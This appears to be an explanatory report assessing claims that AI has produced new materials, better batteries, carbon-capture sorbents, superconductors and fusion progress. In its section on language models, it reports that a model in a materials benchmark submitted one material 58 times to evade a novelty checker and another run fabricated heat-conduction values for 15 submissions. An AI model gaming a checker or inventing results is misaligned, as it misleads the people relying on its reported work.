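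The error comes from calculating at absolute zero. Heat favours disorder, and by the formula for ideal random mixing, mixing two metals equally at 1,000°C lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per metal atom. Metals are two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂, so the reduction is about 30 meV per atom over the whole crystal, as large as the stability margin in the A₃B example. Ordering metals as similar as terbium and samarium would save far less energy.

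False ordering also shows up in symmetry statistics, because giving each metal its own place lowers a crystal's symmetry. The two most common symmetry types among known inorganic crystals account for about 16% of those crystals, but about 2% of GNoME's list.

Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten of the predicted crystals at random and found a known crystal with the same basic structure for each one. Even with so small a sample, this implies, at 95% confidence, that at least about three-quarters of the full list share a basic structure with a known crystal. They did credit the method with producing believable overall compositions, and they expected the list to include some strikingly new compounds. They also pointed out that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds chemists already knew, so a larger stock of real compounds would help.

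According to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind said that it stood by all the paper's claims, that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had deliberately put new elements into known structures. The last point is a reasonable defence, since a known structure with different elements can have quite different properties, but it doesn't answer the objection about false ordering. DeepMind also used the term "candidate materials" in its statement, whereas it had used "new materials" in the headline of its announcement. The claim counts as partly met because DeepMind announced discoveries but delivered a list of predictions.

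### Duplicates in the list

The next complaint was that GNoME had listed some crystals more than once. The same crystal can have many descriptions, depending on which repeating block of atoms one starts from, and Vitaliy Kurlin's group at the University of Liverpool has developed a way to detect matches regardless of the description. *The Crystal Isometry Principle has made transparent the black boxes* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2024) mentioned more than 1,000 pairs of identical entries, citing a paper Kurlin co-wrote that year in the journal IUCrJ. In December 2025, *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (Chawla, Chemical & Engineering News) reported 1,224 exact pairs, 43 triplets and one quadruplet. More than 10% of the stable crystals may be near duplicates of existing ones. Chawla also reported calls for the GNoME paper to be retracted.

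The exact duplicates hardly affect the total, since 1,224 pairs are about 0.3% of the list. But they are a worrying sign of weak checking, because DFT should shift the atoms slightly whenever one element replaces another. Near duplicates matter more to the claim of novelty, but their number depends on how similar two crystals must be to count.

Nature does not seem to have corrected the GNoME paper. *Duplicate dilemma*, Kurlin's April 2026 account of the dispute, describes a correction to another paper that Nature published on the same day in 2023 as GNoME's, but none to the GNoME paper.

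### The robot laboratory

The corrected paper was about the A-Lab, a laboratory at Berkeley where robots make inorganic powders. Its makers wanted to speed up the production of predicted materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it tried to make in 17 days. In DeepMind's announcement, Merchant and Cubuk cited this result as evidence that DeepMind's predictions could lead to real materials.

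The team chose targets that were on the Materials Project's hull or within 10 meV per atom of it, checked them against DeepMind's data, and dropped any likely to react with air. For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them, ground up the product and X-rayed it. When none of the recipes produced a sample that was more than half target material, another program used the results to propose new ones. Only 37% of the 355 recipes worked, so choosing ingredients was harder than one would guess from the 71% success rate.

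Some of the 17 failures happened because the predictions were wrong. The robots tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and kept getting LaMnO₃, a common compound that DFT had wrongly placed 120 meV per atom above the hull. Because DFT made its main competitor look unstable, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ looked stable when it probably wasn't.

The dispute was about the 41 successes and two more that the team obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. X-rays bounce off the layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks. In a method called Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit does not prove that the model is correct, because different crystals can have almost the same pattern. For example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride mix in any proportion, and the mixtures have patterns very similar to those of the pure salts.

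Robert Palgrave of University College London raised objections online within days of publication, and later re-examined all 43 products with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024), concluded that none was new. They judged about two-thirds to be known disordered compounds that the A-Lab had mistaken for the ordered versions in its database. Others were mixtures of known compounds, or compounds that chemists had already reported. In three cases the report appeared after the database's cut-off date, which makes the mistake more forgivable. The paper argued that anyone claiming a new material has to show that known ones can't explain the data.

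Later work supports Leeman and colleagues' main point. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, a 2026 paper, combined an automated search with their manual one and found that 22 of 35 A-Lab successes have a disordered relative already in the literature.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he offered extra data to show that the lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

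In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They had re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, leaving four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and changed "novel materials" in the original paper's title to "inorganic materials".

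That leaves 36 successes out of 57 by the team's count and no new materials by the critics' count. The counts differ in part because the team treats a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues treat it as a different compound, usually a known one. The robots mostly made something close to their targets, but the claim that made the paper famous, dozens of new compounds in 17 days, has not held up.

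Ceder's main argument for the laboratory is its speed. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, it now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If experiments become fast enough, a low success rate matters much less. The difficulty is then identifying what the robots have made. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, reports that the group's newer X-ray software refers doubtful cases to a human expert.

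### MatterGen

GNoME produces a list of crystals for others to search, whereas MatterGen, which Microsoft published in January 2025, generates crystals that should have a property the user asks for. As a demonstration, Microsoft's team asked for crystals with a bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed) of 200 gigapascals (GPa). They chose one of the results, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and had it made. Its measured bulk modulus was 169 GPa, about 15% below the target.

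That is a good result for a first attempt, but Juelsholt (2026) argued in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was not new. The sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing positions, and matched an oxide that chemists first described in 1971. That oxide was in MatterGen's data, but the novelty check missed it. The known oxide's bulk modulus, 181 GPa, is also closer to the target than that of the supposedly new compound.

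Juelsholt also disputed the sample's composition. The original analysis assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is impossible, and this distorted the estimated ratio of the metals. Juelsholt's own fit gave 43% tantalum, compared with the predicted 33%, but this figure could also be wrong because of uncertainty about the X-ray equipment. Chemists disagree about whether a new ratio within a known family counts as a new material.

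MatterGen deserves some credit for identifying a suitably stiff family of compounds, since its data included the known oxide but not the oxide's stiffness. Juelsholt found no known compounds among MatterGen's other published predictions except some iron-based oxides. Microsoft's team had itself warned about disorder.

### How often does a prediction work?

One compound can't establish a success rate. In November 2026, physicists at the University of Florida published a larger test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues). They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, heated some samples at 1,000°C for a week, and compared the X-ray patterns with both ordered and disordered models.

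Eight of the 34 formed an ordered compound at the predicted composition, though in two of them the atoms were arranged differently than predicted. Three of the eight had already been reported, and three others (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si) were completely new. Ten targets came out disordered, although X-rays could not rule out the predicted order for three of them, partly because iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically. Eleven separated into several compounds, and the other five gave either another mixture or something the team couldn't identify. Arc melting is a quick method, so a slower one might produce some of the predicted compounds that didn't form.

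Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

Results elsewhere vary widely, as does the definition of success. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, a 2025 paper, ranked candidates by how easy they should be to make. The team tried to make 24 of them, lost eight that stuck to their crucibles, and made seven of the other 16. Di Gianluca and colleagues also review two studies in which chemists calculated the energies themselves. Narayan and colleagues worked on sulfides and selenides, and Gautier and colleagues worked on a single, well-understood family of three-element compounds.

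| Test | Compounds tried | Made | New to science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* | 16, not counting 8 lost samples | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |

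Gautier and colleagues' success suggests that careful selection matters more than the length of the list. Several of their compounds were at least 130 meV per atom lower in energy than competing compounds, about five times the typical margin of the Florida successes. The Florida group also found that selection mattered. Eleven of its targets were below the hull in one of the main databases, had atoms that would spring back if nudged, and had less than a 20% chance of disorder according to a machine-learning model. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The group worked out these rules after seeing the results, so the rules will probably work less well on new targets. Still, they take almost no effort to apply, and narrow machine learning supplies the tests for disorder and for springing back.

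### Can language models do it?

All the systems above are narrow machine learning or robotics. The claim that more powerful general AI would speed up discovery needs evidence about general models, which the company Discovered Materials has tried to provide. Its *Material Discovery Bench* (2026) tested seven language models on finding computer-chip materials that conduct heat well and insulate electrically. The models ran simulations on their own, and each candidate had to meet targets for heat conduction, insulation, stiffness and stability. The models also had to write a recipe for making each candidate.

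The models found more than 500 previously unknown materials that met the targets in calculations. Only one had a plausible recipe, which came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders found critical flaws in 81% of that model's 80 recipes, 96% of the 222 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and all 43 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Some recipes would have been dangerous to try.

Some of the computed discoveries weren't real either. In one early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, each time describing it with a larger repeating block, and the novelty checker didn't detect the duplicates. Kurlin's group found the same weakness in GNoME's list. In another run, the model made up heat-conduction values for 15 submissions in a row.

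Discovered Materials has a commercial interest in the subject. The grader was a language model applying rules that human experts had written and checked, so its assessments of the recipes are also predictions. The task was unusually hard because chip makers need these materials as thin films, which are difficult to deposit. The company is now trying in its own laboratory to make the one material with a plausible recipe.

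## Has AI produced better batteries, carbon capture or superconductors?

None of the best-known candidates has led to a better battery, a carbon capture plant or a power line. A battery electrolyte from Microsoft and a US government laboratory got furthest. It worked in a test battery, but at room temperature it probably conducts ions about 20,000 times worse than an established rival. Meta's carbon capture candidates are still calculations. Researchers have found six real superconductors with the help of machine learning, but these work only within seven degrees of absolute zero. The best-known statistical evidence that AI speeds up materials research came from a paper that MIT has since disowned.

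### From 32 million candidates to one electrolyte

Lithium ions move between a battery's two electrodes through the electrolyte, which must let ions pass but block electrons. Today's lithium-ion batteries use a flammable liquid electrolyte. A solid one would be safer and might let a battery store more energy, but good solid electrolytes are hard to find.

Microsoft announced in *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024) that it and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, had found a new solid electrolyte. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the search. The researchers generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, then tested them in stages, starting with the fastest tests. Narrow machine learning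 did most of the early sorting, and slower physics calculations checked the remaining candidates.

| Test | Candidates left |
| --- | --- |
| None yet | 32,598,079 |
| Predicted to be stable | 589,609 |
| Contains enough lithium and blocks electrons | 8,795 |
| Withstands the voltages in a battery | 583 |
| Lets lithium move fast enough in simulations | 147 |
| Soft, light and free of certain costly elements | 23 |

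The whole search took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines. Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery* (2024) quotes Shyue Ping Ong, a materials scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved. Ong liked that the work went "all the way from start to finish", because earlier studies had usually stopped before anyone made the material.

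The laboratory results were less impressive than the speed. The PNNL chemists tried to make four yttrium chlorides, but three of the attempts produced the usual form of Li₃YCl₆, an already well-known electrolyte. The fourth compound, Na₂LiYCl₆, formed in the predicted structure, that of the known compound Na₃YCl₆ with lithium replacing a third of the sodium. All four target compounds were 15 to 39 meV per atom above the convex hull, and Na₂LiYCl₆ was the closest to it.

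Chen and colleagues had calculated that Na₂LiYCl₆ would conduct 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) at 27°C. They measured 0.0022 mS/cm at 100°C. Ions move faster in the heat, so the value at room temperature must be lower still. The measured activation energy, the barrier an ion has to cross when it hops, was 0.6 electronvolts, which allows a rough estimate:

conductivity at 27°C ≈ 0.0022 × exp[−(0.6 / k) × (1/300 − 1/373)] ≈ 0.00002 mS/cm

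Here k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin) and the temperatures are in kelvin. The result is about 5,000 times lower than the prediction. *A stable cathode-solid electrolyte composite* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports conductivities of 0.5 to 0.7 mS/cm for Li₃YCl₆ and a similar bromide, more than 20,000 times higher than that result.

A gap that large would limit an ordinary battery using Na₂LiYCl₆ to a tiny fraction of its normal current. If the electrolyte were 0.03 mm thick and carried a modest one milliamp per square centimetre, pushing that current through Li₃YCl₆ would take about 0.006 volts. Na₂LiYCl₆ at room temperature would need more than 100 volts, and a lithium battery supplies about 4.

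PNNL built a battery, and Microsoft reported that it worked at room temperature and at about 80°C. But Microsoft gave no figures for its capacity, charging speed or lifetime. It also didn't say which of PNNL's several mixtures the battery contained, and some had more lithium and better conductivity than others. PNNL (2024) said that the compound needed more work to compete with published benchmarks. According to Utility Dive, researchers warned that it might not work at scale.

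The electrolyte reached the third of the five steps, a working device, without properly passing the second, because it didn't behave as predicted. It doesn't seem to have gone any further. The paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 2024. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of the field by Cheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), described only the original results.

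### Where the 70% comes from

Microsoft said the new electrolyte used about 70% less lithium. The figure fits the chemical formula, since Na₂LiYCl₆ has one lithium atom where Li₃YCl₆ has three, a cut of 67%. In one paragraph Microsoft compared its material with others "announced by industry", which is reasonable if it meant other solid electrolytes. In another it compared the material with existing lithium-ion batteries, and the claim does not hold for that comparison.

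Most of the lithium in a lithium-ion battery is in the positive electrode, and the liquid electrolyte holds only a few per cent. A litre of that liquid typically contains about one mole of lithium, while a litre of Na₂LiYCl₆ contains six or seven, based on its formula and a density of a little under 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Replacing the liquid with the new solid would therefore increase the lithium in the electrolyte without reducing the amount the electrode needs.

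Using less lithium also lowered the material's conductivity across the range of mixtures that Chen and colleagues tested. *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Solid Ion Conductors* (2025), which ran simulations with a newer Microsoft model called MatterSim, also found that adding sodium to this family of materials lowers conductivity significantly. Yan Zeng, a materials scientist at Florida State University, had told Science News that researchers would not usually mix the two metals, since the ions might get in each other's way. Zeng saw the mixture as a sign that AI could "step out of the box". That is a fair hope in general, but in this case the usual practice looks sound.

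Chen and colleagues chose to compare Na₂LiYCl₆ with the all-sodium compound Na₃YCl₆, and it is a real improvement on that compound. They describe the gain as more than 100-fold, but it is about 37-fold by their own figures. They also admit that their voltage test would have rejected most known electrolytes, including some of the best, and that their models covered only perfectly ordered crystals, whereas fast lithium conductors are often disordered.

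Cheng and colleagues describe a more successful search for electrolytes, in which language models helped to extract data from papers on metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. The team then looked for frameworks that resembled known electrolytes and picked one called NOTT-400. Its conductivity at room temperature was 0.31 mS/cm, over 10,000 times the estimate for Na₂LiYCl₆. Similar frameworks that chemists had already tested conduct about as well, so the project found a new use for a known material but didn't set a record. Cheng and colleagues also stress that high conductivity alone doesn't make a practical electrolyte, because many solid batteries fail where the electrolyte meets the electrodes.

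### Over a hundred sorbents for carbon dioxide

MOFs are also candidates for direct air capture, the removal of carbon dioxide from ordinary air. Their pores can hold gas, and chemists can vary their metals and linking molecules almost endlessly. In 2023 Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology released OpenDAC, a set of calculations meant to help find suitable MOFs. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 38 million DFT calculations on over 8,400 MOFs containing carbon dioxide, water or both. The researchers also trained machine-learning models to give similar answers much faster, and reported a large number of MOFs with "promising properties" for air capture.

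According to an October 2025 feature in Nature, the team predicted that more than 100 of the MOFs had places that would bind carbon dioxide strongly. Chemists had already reported making these MOFs, so OpenDAC avoids the main objection to GNoME. But Berend Smit, a computational chemist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told Nature that the candidates are not viable for air capture, and suggested that an exciting tool had left the team "a little bit blinded to the reality".

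A sorbent that captures carbon dioxide from air has to do more than bind it strongly. Only about one molecule in 2,400 in the air is carbon dioxide. At 25°C and 50% humidity there are nearly 40 water molecules for each one, so a sorbent that binds water as strongly as carbon dioxide will mostly fill up with water. The sorbent also has to release the carbon dioxide when heated, and the more strongly it binds the gas, the more heat that takes.

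The 2023 calculations included water but not nitrogen or oxygen, which make up about 99% of dry air. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (2025), from the same team, adds both and contains nearly 60 million calculations on 15,000 MOFs. The team presents it as a tool for identifying sorbents and for "eventual" modelling of the capture process, which is a modest and accurate description.

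OpenDAC has succeeded as a dataset, since anyone can use it and the second version fixes a serious gap in the first. As a source of sorbents, it is still at the first step. Researchers could answer Smit by blowing damp air through some of the hundred candidates and measuring how much carbon dioxide they remove and how much energy that takes. The experiment would be small compared with 38 million calculations, and a forecaster would learn much more from it.

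### Superconductors near absolute zero

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below its critical temperature. In July 2026, news outlets reported that machine learning had helped find two new superconductors, YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂. The ruthenium atoms in both form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. The researchers who found them belong to SuperC, a consortium coordinated by Aalto University in Finland.

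*Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2025) describes how a consortium used machine learning to screen a family of kagome compounds, then ran detailed quantum calculations on the promising ones. The screening picked out YRu₃B₂ but passed over LuRu₃B₂, because a calculation suggested that its atoms might not hold their positions at low temperature. The researchers made both anyway, and confirmed with magnetic, heat and electrical measurements that both superconduct throughout most or all of the sample.

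The calculated critical temperatures were 3.37 kelvin (K) for YRu₃B₂ and 1.88 K for LuRu₃B₂. The measured values were 0.81 K and 0.95 K, so the predictions were too high by factors of about four and two, and they ranked the compounds in the wrong order. A separate team, Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues (2025), in *YRu3B2*, found superconductivity in YRu₃B₂ at 0.63 K, after a different machine-learning study had predicted 2.1 K. This is good confirmation that the effect is real. The team also matched their crystal to one that chemists had already described, so the compound was already known and the new discovery was its superconductivity.

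The other four compounds came from ElementsClaw, a system that researchers at Renmin University of China, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and other institutions built and described in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026). It is some of the better evidence for general-purpose AI in materials research, because a language model did part of the work. A specialised model, trained on 125 million molecules and crystals, first flagged likely superconductors in existing databases. OpenAI's GPT-5 then searched the literature on these materials and sorted them into 158 confirmed superconductors, 385 confirmed failures and 981 without a clear answer. Li and colleagues used the first two groups to train a classifier, which screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of processor time and picked 68,000 candidates.

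The system also found 66 confirmed superconductors that were missing from a standard database. Searching scattered literature this way is useful, and few researchers would have the patience for it. The researchers then made four of the candidates, which had critical temperatures of 2.5 to 6.5 K.

The reported average error in predicted critical temperature is about 1 K, but this compares the model with other calculations, not with laboratory measurements. Calculated and measured temperatures can differ widely, as they did for the kagome compounds.

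The four may also be less new than they look. Three of them (Zr₃ScRe₈, HfZrRe₄ and Zr₄VRe₇) have the same 1:2 ratio as ZrRe₂, with a few atoms swapped for similar ones. Physicists have known since the 1960s that ZrRe₂ superconducts at around 6 K. If the swapped atoms sit at random positions, these are mixtures based on an old superconductor. Such disorder is common, and Johannes Margraf's group estimates, using a model, that it affects 80 to 84% of GNoME's stable crystals, according to Nature.

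| Material | Superconducts below |
| --- | --- |
| YRu₃B₂ | 0.81 K (0.63 K in the second laboratory) |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 0.95 K |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | 2.5 K |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | 3.5 K |
| HfZrRe₄ | 5.9 K |
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | 6.5 K |
| Niobium-titanium, used in hospital scanners since the last century | about 9 K |
| Copper-oxide superconductors, used in a few power cables | about 90 K or more |

### Why 6.5 K is no use for a power line

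A superconducting cable saves the energy that an ordinary cable loses as heat, but something has to keep it cold. Heat leaks in along the whole length, and a refrigerator has to pump it out. Physics sets a minimum for the work this takes:

work per unit of heat removed = (room temperature − cable temperature) / cable temperature

Removing one unit of heat takes at least 2.8 units of work at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and 69 at 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium. At 0.5 K, roughly where the kagome compounds would have to run, it takes nearly 600. Real refrigerators need several times these minimums. This is why existing superconducting cables use copper oxides and liquid nitrogen, and why a new material that superconducts at 6.5 K doesn't improve on them.

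Magnetic fields are another obstacle, because every current creates one and a strong enough field destroys superconductivity. For the two kagome compounds, the limit is about 0.1 tesla even at absolute zero. A cable with a radius of one centimetre carrying 5,000 amps produces that field at its surface. Supply would also be difficult, because the kagome compounds need ruthenium, the ElementsClaw compounds need rhenium, and the world produces only tens of tonnes of each a year.

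Several news reports nonetheless linked the July results to superconductors that work at room temperature, about 293 K. ECOticias headlined its report *The search for room-temperature superconductors just got a huge boost* (2026), though the article made clear that the new compounds don't work at room temperature. In *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, Zhu and Xu (2026) wrote that the result brought new hope of finding such materials. Aalto encouraged the connection in *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more*, where Päivi Törmä, who leads SuperC, said that global energy consumption "could be slashed" if a room-temperature superconductor replaced ordinary conductors in uses such as computers and data centres. The university also stated, in *How to search for a material that does not yet exist*, that the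 two compounds work at one kelvin, "far from room temperature".

Törmä says that researchers have found more than 7,000 superconductors, mostly by luck, and have predicted only about 20. Physicists did predict the hydrogen-rich compounds that now hold the temperature record before anyone made them, as Albu Mustaf and colleagues point out. If machine learning lets researchers screen billions of compounds, they should find more superconductors. But the hydrogen-rich compounds work only under extreme pressure, and two successes near 1 K are little evidence that a room-temperature superconductor exists.

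SuperC aims to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2033, one of the few promises here that will be easy to check once it falls due. Grids lose roughly 8% of the world's electricity between power station and customer. If superconductors removed all of that loss, they would avoid a little over 1 GtCO2e a year at today's emissions, but this would require replacing most of the world's wires.

### The study that MIT disowned

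Testing whether AI speeds up discovery in general requires comparing researchers who have the tools with researchers who don't, because individual materials can't show it. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student in economics at MIT, released a paper that seemed to make this comparison. It described a US company that had given an AI tool to its roughly 1,000 materials researchers in stages. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

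The paper provided evidence that optimists had lacked, with a comparison group and figures that followed the benefit from the first step to products. The figures looked believable because the gain shrank along the way. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the paper, according to Futurism. Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* used it to argue that hopes for AI-designed materials were "no pipe-dream". Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, among the documents connected with the case.

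On 16 May 2025, after investigating allegations about Toner-Rodgers's paper, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the preprint to be marked as withdrawn and contacted the Quarterly Journal of Economics, where he had submitted it. Student privacy law prevents MIT from publishing its findings, but it said that he had left. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists whom the paper thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on its results. They spoke out because they feared that it was already influencing projections of what AI would do for science.

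The disavowal means the 44% figure no longer counts as evidence, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help materials researchers. Forecasters should therefore use whatever estimate the other evidence supports. Articles from before May 2025 still carry the figure, so anyone who finds a similar number in a later forecast should check its source.

### Companies that sell AI-designed materials

Some of the people who made the early predictions have since started companies. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author on the GNoME paper, co-founded Periodic Labs in California. Jonathan Godwin left DeepMind in 2022 and founded Orbital Materials in London. According to Al Majalla, a third company, CuspAI, aims to build a system that can design the right MOF for any environmental conditions, and then apply the same approach to the rest of materials science.

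The founders' claims are more cautious than those in the announcements that made the field famous. Cubuk told Nature that many of GNoME's ordered crystals will probably turn out to be disordered, and that simulating a material doesn't turn it into a product. Godwin called it "pretty implausible" to describe 2.2 million things as new materials when nobody had made them.

It is unclear what the three companies have delivered that works outside a computer. They have good reasons to keep a promising material secret while they apply for patents, so a lack of published measurements wouldn't mean they had failed. Their fundraising only reflects what investors hope for. A sorbent could be judged by how much carbon dioxide it captures from outdoor air per kilogram of sorbent, how much energy it uses per tonne captured, and how many cycles it survives. An electrolyte could be judged by its conductivity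 at 25°C and how many times a full-sized battery containing it can be charged before wearing out.

Faster laboratories may produce results sooner. Cheng and colleagues report that MatSource Tech, a Chinese start-up, set up an automated platform in early 2026 that can make and test more than 100 samples of solid electrolyte a day, though that figure describes capacity rather than results. The laboratory is the right place to save time, because Microsoft's search went through 32 million candidates in under 80 hours, while PNNL then spent about six months getting one of them into a battery.

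## Has AI brought fusion power closer?

AI has helped physicists control fusion experiments that last for seconds, but it has so far done little about the main obstacles to building a power plant. The boldest fusion promise connected with the AI industry didn't depend on AI. Helion, in which Sam Altman is a leading investor, promised net electricity in 2024 and power for Microsoft by 2028. It missed the 2024 date and has loosened the 2028 one.

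### The meanings of energy gain

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only in a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms. The plasma has to be hotter than about 100 million °C and stay hot, dense and stable long enough for many nuclei to fuse.

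People use "energy gain" for quite different achievements. Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that reaches the fuel. In 2022 the US National Ignition Facility reached a scientific gain of about 1.5 when lasers delivered about 2 megajoules (MJ) to a target that released 3.15 MJ. But the lasers used about 422 MJ of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). A generator that turned 40% of the fusion energy into electricity would have returned 0.3% of that.

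Net electricity means that the whole machine generates more electricity than it uses. A rough condition is:

heating efficiency × generating efficiency × (1 + scientific gain) > 1

If heating is 50% efficient and a steam turbine 40%, the scientific gain has to exceed 4 before a plant produces surplus electricity. To sell power, the plant also has to run for long periods, make its own tritium (which barely exists in nature), survive neutron damage and charge a price that customers will pay. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist at the international fusion project ITER, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time. He told the Financial Times that nobody could sell such power.

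### Controlling the plasma

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat, but makes it more likely to drift up or down into the wall. Engineers normally use separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and have to redo much of the design whenever physicists want a new shape.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced the existing magnet controllers on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, with a single neural network. The network took in sensor readings and the plasma shape and current that the physicists wanted, and updated the voltages for 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The team trained the network in a simulator, and it then controlled the real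 machine without further training.

In the basic test, the network controlled the plasma for about 0.9 seconds. It typically kept the plasma's edge within 0.75 centimetres of the target and its current within 0.5%, better than the goals of 2 centimetres and 3%. The network also handled a tall plasma whose drift grew almost threefold every 0.7 milliseconds, leaving time for about seven corrections in each interval. In another test it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues thought that existing methods could probably do this too, but would take much more work. So the main benefit is quicker and more flexible research. Shape control does not address tritium supply or neutron damage.

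The next experiment dealt with a more serious obstacle, tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break and heat escapes. They are the main cause of disruptions, or sudden collapses of the plasma, and even a few disruptions could permanently damage the inner wall of ITER's tokamak. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a way to avoid tearing on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States.

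The controller took in profiles of the plasma's density, temperature, rotation, pressure and magnetic field. It could change the total power of the beams heating the plasma and the triangularity of the plasma's cross-section. A separate model predicted the risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the controller scored more points for higher pressure as long as that risk stayed below a threshold, and lost points when it didn't.

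| Run on DIII-D | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional control, high pressure | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Conventional control, lower pressure | Stable |
| AI control, threshold 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds |
| AI control, threshold 0.5 | Stable until the planned end |
| AI control, threshold 0.7 | Stable until the planned end, at a higher estimated risk |

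The longest warning in these runs, 300 milliseconds, came in the AI run that failed. The controller called for less beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set and that the training had left out. That looks easy to fix. It is harder to tell how often the method would work, since five runs can't establish a rate, and Seo and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. The cautious conventional run was also stable, so the AI's advantage over it was better performance.

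Avoiding disruptions would matter a great deal to any tokamak power plant. But a plant would have to avoid them for months, probably with fewer instruments, because neutrons damage the instruments. The experiment also has no bearing on fuel supply, materials or cost.

### DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion

DeepMind's current fusion partner is Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a 2018 MIT spin-off that is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The partnership, announced in October 2025, formalised work begun four years earlier, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). CFS planned to use TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator, to find efficient ways of running SPARC before switching it on fully. The companies also planned to test DeepMind's software for operating the machine, building on the work in Switzerland.

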